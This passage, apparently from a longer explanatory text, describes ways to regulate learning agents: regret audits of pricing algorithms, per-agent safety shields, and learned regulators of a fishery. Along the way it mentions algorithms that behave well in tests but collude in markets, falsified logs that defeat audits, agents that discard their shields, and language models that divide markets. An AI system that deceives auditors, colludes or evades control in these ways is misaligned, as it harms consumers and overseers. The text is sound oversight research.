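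This is partly the fisher's error. A fine of 10 is far too small to satisfy the condition, but it would keep this fisher compliant for about 120 rounds at a time. A regulator that tested its fines only on such learners would overestimate how well those fines deter better learners.

### Auditing a seller's own log

A regulator can check a fishing quota by weighing the catch, but some rules concern how an agent chose its action. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit for sellers whose algorithms may have learned to keep prices high. They reject inspecting source code, because it reveals little about a neural network. They also reject laboratory testing, because an algorithm can behave well in a test and badly in the market, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road.

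The auditor reads a log that the seller's algorithm keeps while it operates. For each round, the log contains the probability the algorithm assigned to each price, the price it posted and the seller's sales at that price. The log doesn't need to contain any rival's prices.

From this log, the auditor estimates the seller's calibrated regret. Whereas ordinary regret compares the seller's profit with that of one fixed price, calibrated regret allows a separate replacement for each price, such as "charge 0.60 whenever you charged 0.66". If c is the seller's cost and xₜ(p) is the demand it faces in round t at price p, its profit is uₜ(p) = (p − c)xₜ(p), and its calibrated regret over T rounds is

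R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ E[ uₜ(σ(p)) − uₜ(p) ],

where σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, and the average E is over the seller's own price probabilities.

Hartline and colleagues illustrate why the stricter measure matters with a seller that can recognise buyers who place a low value on both its goods and its rival's. The seller charges those buyers 0.30 and matches its rival's inflated price of 0.66 for the rest. No single price for all buyers would have earned more, so its ordinary regret is not positive. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

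The log includes sales only at the posted price, so the auditor must estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices. For each round, it divides the sales at the posted price by the probability that the seller would post that price, and counts zero sales at every other price. If a seller posts 0.50 in a tenth of rounds and sells 0.4 units each time, each of those rounds counts as 4 and the rest count as 0, which averages to the correct 0.4. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is at most twice the tolerated level.

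Suppose two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers' values for each good are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the sellers competed, they would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. If they charge 0.60 and 0.65 instead, seller 1 sells to 33.9% of buyers and earns 0.1694 per buyer. If seller 1 cut its price to 0.50, it would sell to 43.9% and earn 0.1755, so its regret is about 0.006.

Auditing one seller at a time suits agents with private records because a seller can pass the audit using only its own log, whatever its rivals do. The audit also does not depend on whether pricing algorithms learn to punish one another, because it flags a price that was not the seller's best response to the demand it faced, whether threats or poor exploration kept the price there.

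### What a pass means

A seller that passes the audit has set prices close to its best response for some plausible cost. The auditor usually knows only a range of possible costs and picks the one that favours the seller most. In the example, if seller 1's cost were 0.3 instead of 0.1, then 0.60 would be its best price and its regret would be zero.

Trained sellers produce prices that look like this. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) ran two Q-learning sellers against each other 100 times, for a million rounds each. Most runs ended at the inflated prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. Going by these estimates alone, an auditor using a threshold of 0.006 would catch the seller if the auditor knew its cost, but miss it if a cost of 0.3 seemed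 plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest that pricing software could log the cost its user enters.

The audit tests only the outcome, so a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and an honest one passes if the coin picks the honest one. Failing does not prove collusion, because a seller that is bad at setting prices also has high regret. Hartline and colleagues accept that such sellers can fail, since good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain.

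The original audit also fails honest sellers that never try some prices. The 2025 refinement doesn't automatically fail them, but it assumes the worst about the missing data. Because demand doesn't rise with price, sales at an untried price cannot exceed sales at the nearest lower price that the seller tried. If it tried no lower price, the auditor assumes every buyer would have bought. A seller with a cost of 0.1 that always charged 0.60 would fail, since the auditor would assume it could have earned 0.45 per buyer at 0.55. To pass, a seller has to try enough prices to show that its price was reasonable.

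The audit needs a lot of data. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices up to 1, gives each a probability of at least 1% in every round, and must show a regret of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The published formula requires about 6.8 billion rounds for a reliable verdict, and even a seller with no regret cannot pass in fewer than 1.7 billion. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is large and recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

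Low regret is the right standard only when the norm is to compete. Under a fishing quota, it would rate a fisher who complies worse than one who overfishes, because keeping the quota adds to the fisher's regret. The auditor should instead compare the logged catches with the quota.

### One shield per agent

An outside party can also prevent violations instead of punishing them, an approach called regimentation. One example is a shield, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. With several agents, a central shield checks their joint action, so every agent has to communicate with it before each move.

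Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split a central shield into one shield per agent, after which the agents no longer need to communicate. The separate shields must meet two conditions:

- Any combination of actions that the individual shields allow must be safe.
- Each shield must be able to keep track of the situation without seeing what the other agents did.

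Suppose two fishers can each land 5, 10 or 15 fish, and the lake can support a total of 20. Six of the nine combinations are safe. The method starts from any safe combination and checks one additional action at a time, rejecting it if it would be unsafe in combination with any action the other shield already allows. If it starts from 10 and 10, it can let both fishers land 5 as well. It rejects 15 for either of them, because the other might land 10. If it starts from 5 and 5 and checks fisher 1's actions first, it lets fisher 1 land any amount and then has to hold fisher 2 to 5. Melcer and colleagues compare this priority to a right of way.

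| Arrangement | Safe combinations allowed |
|---|---|
| Central shield | 6 of 6 |
| Separate shields, each fisher lands up to 10 | 4 of 6 |
| Separate shields, fisher 1 has right of way | 3 of 6 |
| Each fisher must be safe even if the other has no shield | 1 of 6 |

If separate shields let each fisher land up to 10, fisher 1 cannot land 15 even when fisher 2 lands only 5. Agents lose more freedom when the right action depends entirely on what others do. If a rule requires an even number of agents to take some action, the only solution without communication is to fix every agent's choice in advance.

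Melcer and colleagues prove that the separate shields enforce the same safety rule as the central one. In their experiments, agents with separate shields were always safe and performed about as well as those with a central shield. However, all agents had to see the same safety-relevant information.

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024) removes that requirement. In one example, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. The pair is always safe if the designer fixes agent 2's action and lets agent 1 adapt to the state. If the designer fixes agent 1's action instead, agent 2 cannot know what to do. The number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues search them with a SAT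 solver, a program that looks for a consistent set of yes-or-no choices. No algorithm can solve every case of this problem, and theirs sometimes reports failure even though a shield may exist.

Other researchers try to make shields less restrictive. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida introduce a language for specifying safe joint behaviour among agents that cannot communicate. They criticise earlier local shields for ignoring the history of interaction. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learn to choose among contracts, which are sets of mutual guarantees that designers have already certified as safe. In the fishery, one contract could give the right of way to fisher 1 and another to fisher 2.

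Shields usually also need a model of the environment and a precise safety rule. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both requirements, but only for cooperative agents that see everything.

All of this works only if every agent keeps its shield. Melcer and colleagues state in their 2024 paper that they assume all agents follow the protocol. If fisher 2 removes its shield and lands 15 fish while fisher 1 lands its permitted 10, the total is 25. Fisher 1's shield could prevent this only by limiting fisher 1 to 5 fish in every round, as in the last row of the table.

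### A regulator that learns the rules

Audits and shields enforce a rule that somebody has already chosen, but in *Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning* (Cheang, Brandão and Sichman, 2022), a learning agent chooses the rule. Five participants share a resource, and each can take up to 1,500 units at a time. After every five steps, a stock of R units grows by 0.3R(1 − R/50,000). Growth peaks at 3,750 units, or 750 per participant, when the stock is 25,000.

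The regulator sees the remaining stock and how recent growth compares with recent consumption. It then sets a limit l and a fine multiplier λ for the next period. Its reward is proportional to total consumption. A participant whose consumption c exceeds the limit pays a fine of (c − l)(λ + 1), so it loses the whole excess plus λ times the excess. Participants see the stock and the current limit and multiplier, but not one another's actions.

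Without the regulator, the participants exhausted the resource early in every episode, and at first they did so with it too. After about 500 episodes, the regulator learned that a lower limit increased total consumption, and it gradually moved the limit towards 750. By the end of training, total consumption was fairly close to the benchmark of 750,000 units per episode, the most the resource can grow in 200 growth steps.

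In a later paper, *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency* (Cheang, José and Sichman), the regulator revised the rule every 50, 100, 200 or 500 steps. Revising it every 50 steps gave the highest consumption, around 600,000, until about the 4,000th episode, when consumption fell by roughly a third. Cheang and colleagues suspect that training became unstable. When the regulator revised the rule every 500 steps, consumption never reached the level it did under the more frequent schedules.

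Cheang and colleagues also fixed the multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3, and the two larger values tended to produce higher consumption. In principle, any positive multiplier makes it unprofitable to exceed the limit in a given step. But a participant that exceeds the limit by 100 units has a net loss of only 50 at the lowest multiplier, compared with 300 at the highest. They suggest that the smaller loss is a weaker signal to learn from.

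These results depend on perfect detection, because the environment measures what each participant takes and deducts the fine every time. If it caught only 4% of violations, as in the audit example, the multiplier would have to exceed 24, but the later experiments cap it at 3. The participants are also not fully independent learners, because they train a single shared policy.

The regulator's own incentives matter too. Cheang and colleagues reward it for total consumption, which is close to the group's interest, but warn that a badly designed regulator could make everyone worse off. For example, a regulator that earned the fines would profit from setting a limit that participants often broke. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) goes further by having the incentive designer account for how its incentives change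 what the agents learn. The designer induced selfish agents to cooperate almost optimally in simple test problems.

### Who has access and authority

All these methods assume that an outsider can observe or control each agent. *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, which also studies a governor that learns rules, states that restricting agents requires some physical control over the system, and it assumes that agents obey the restrictions. The harbour has no such control over a boat in the middle of the lake, but digital platforms often do, because agents there can act only by sending messages through the platform. A platform can block a message without knowing anything about the policy that produced it.

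Access to a log is useful only if the log is accurate. Hartline and colleagues note that a seller can use cryptography to prove that it drew its price from the distribution it logged, but this doesn't prove that the log includes every sale. An auditor can check for missing sales if a payment company or a platform keeps its own record, and a fishery inspector can compare logbooks with weights recorded at the dock. Without an independent record, false entries weaken deterrence. If violators falsify half of the records that would have convicted them, the conviction rate falls from 80% to 40% and the minimum fine rises from 25.6 to 52.6 fish. If false records make violators look exactly like compliant fishers, no fine can deter violations.

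The auditor also needs the power to act on what it finds. American courts generally require evidence of an express agreement before they punish sellers for collusion, so a failed regret audit would not currently be enough to punish a seller. Hartline and colleagues propose a new legal rule that would require pricing algorithms to pass the audit.

### Rules about joint conduct

Even accurate logs and full authority are not enough to enforce a rule about what several agents do together. Suppose two sellers divide a market, so that one sells only in the north and the other only in the south. Each can then charge a monopoly price, which is its best response to the demand it faces. Both would pass a regret audit, because the audit checks their prices but not which customers they avoid. *Institutional AI* describes earlier work in which language models divided markets in this way.

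Or suppose ten fishers may each visit a spawning ground, but no more than five at once. If six go in the same round, each boat's log shows only a permitted visit. An auditor can find the violation by comparing the logs from that round. But if it audits each boat independently in 5% of rounds, the chance that it audits all six in that round is one in 64 million. With the same number of audits, it could check all ten boats in 5% of rounds and find every violation in those rounds.

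Even then, six logs from a crowded spawning ground may not show which boat should have stayed away. The harbour can solve this by assigning each boat certain days on the ground, with five boats a day, much as a designer splits a central shield. A single log is then enough to prove a violation and identify the violator. But when a boat stays in port on its assigned day, its place goes unused because the other boats can't know it is free.
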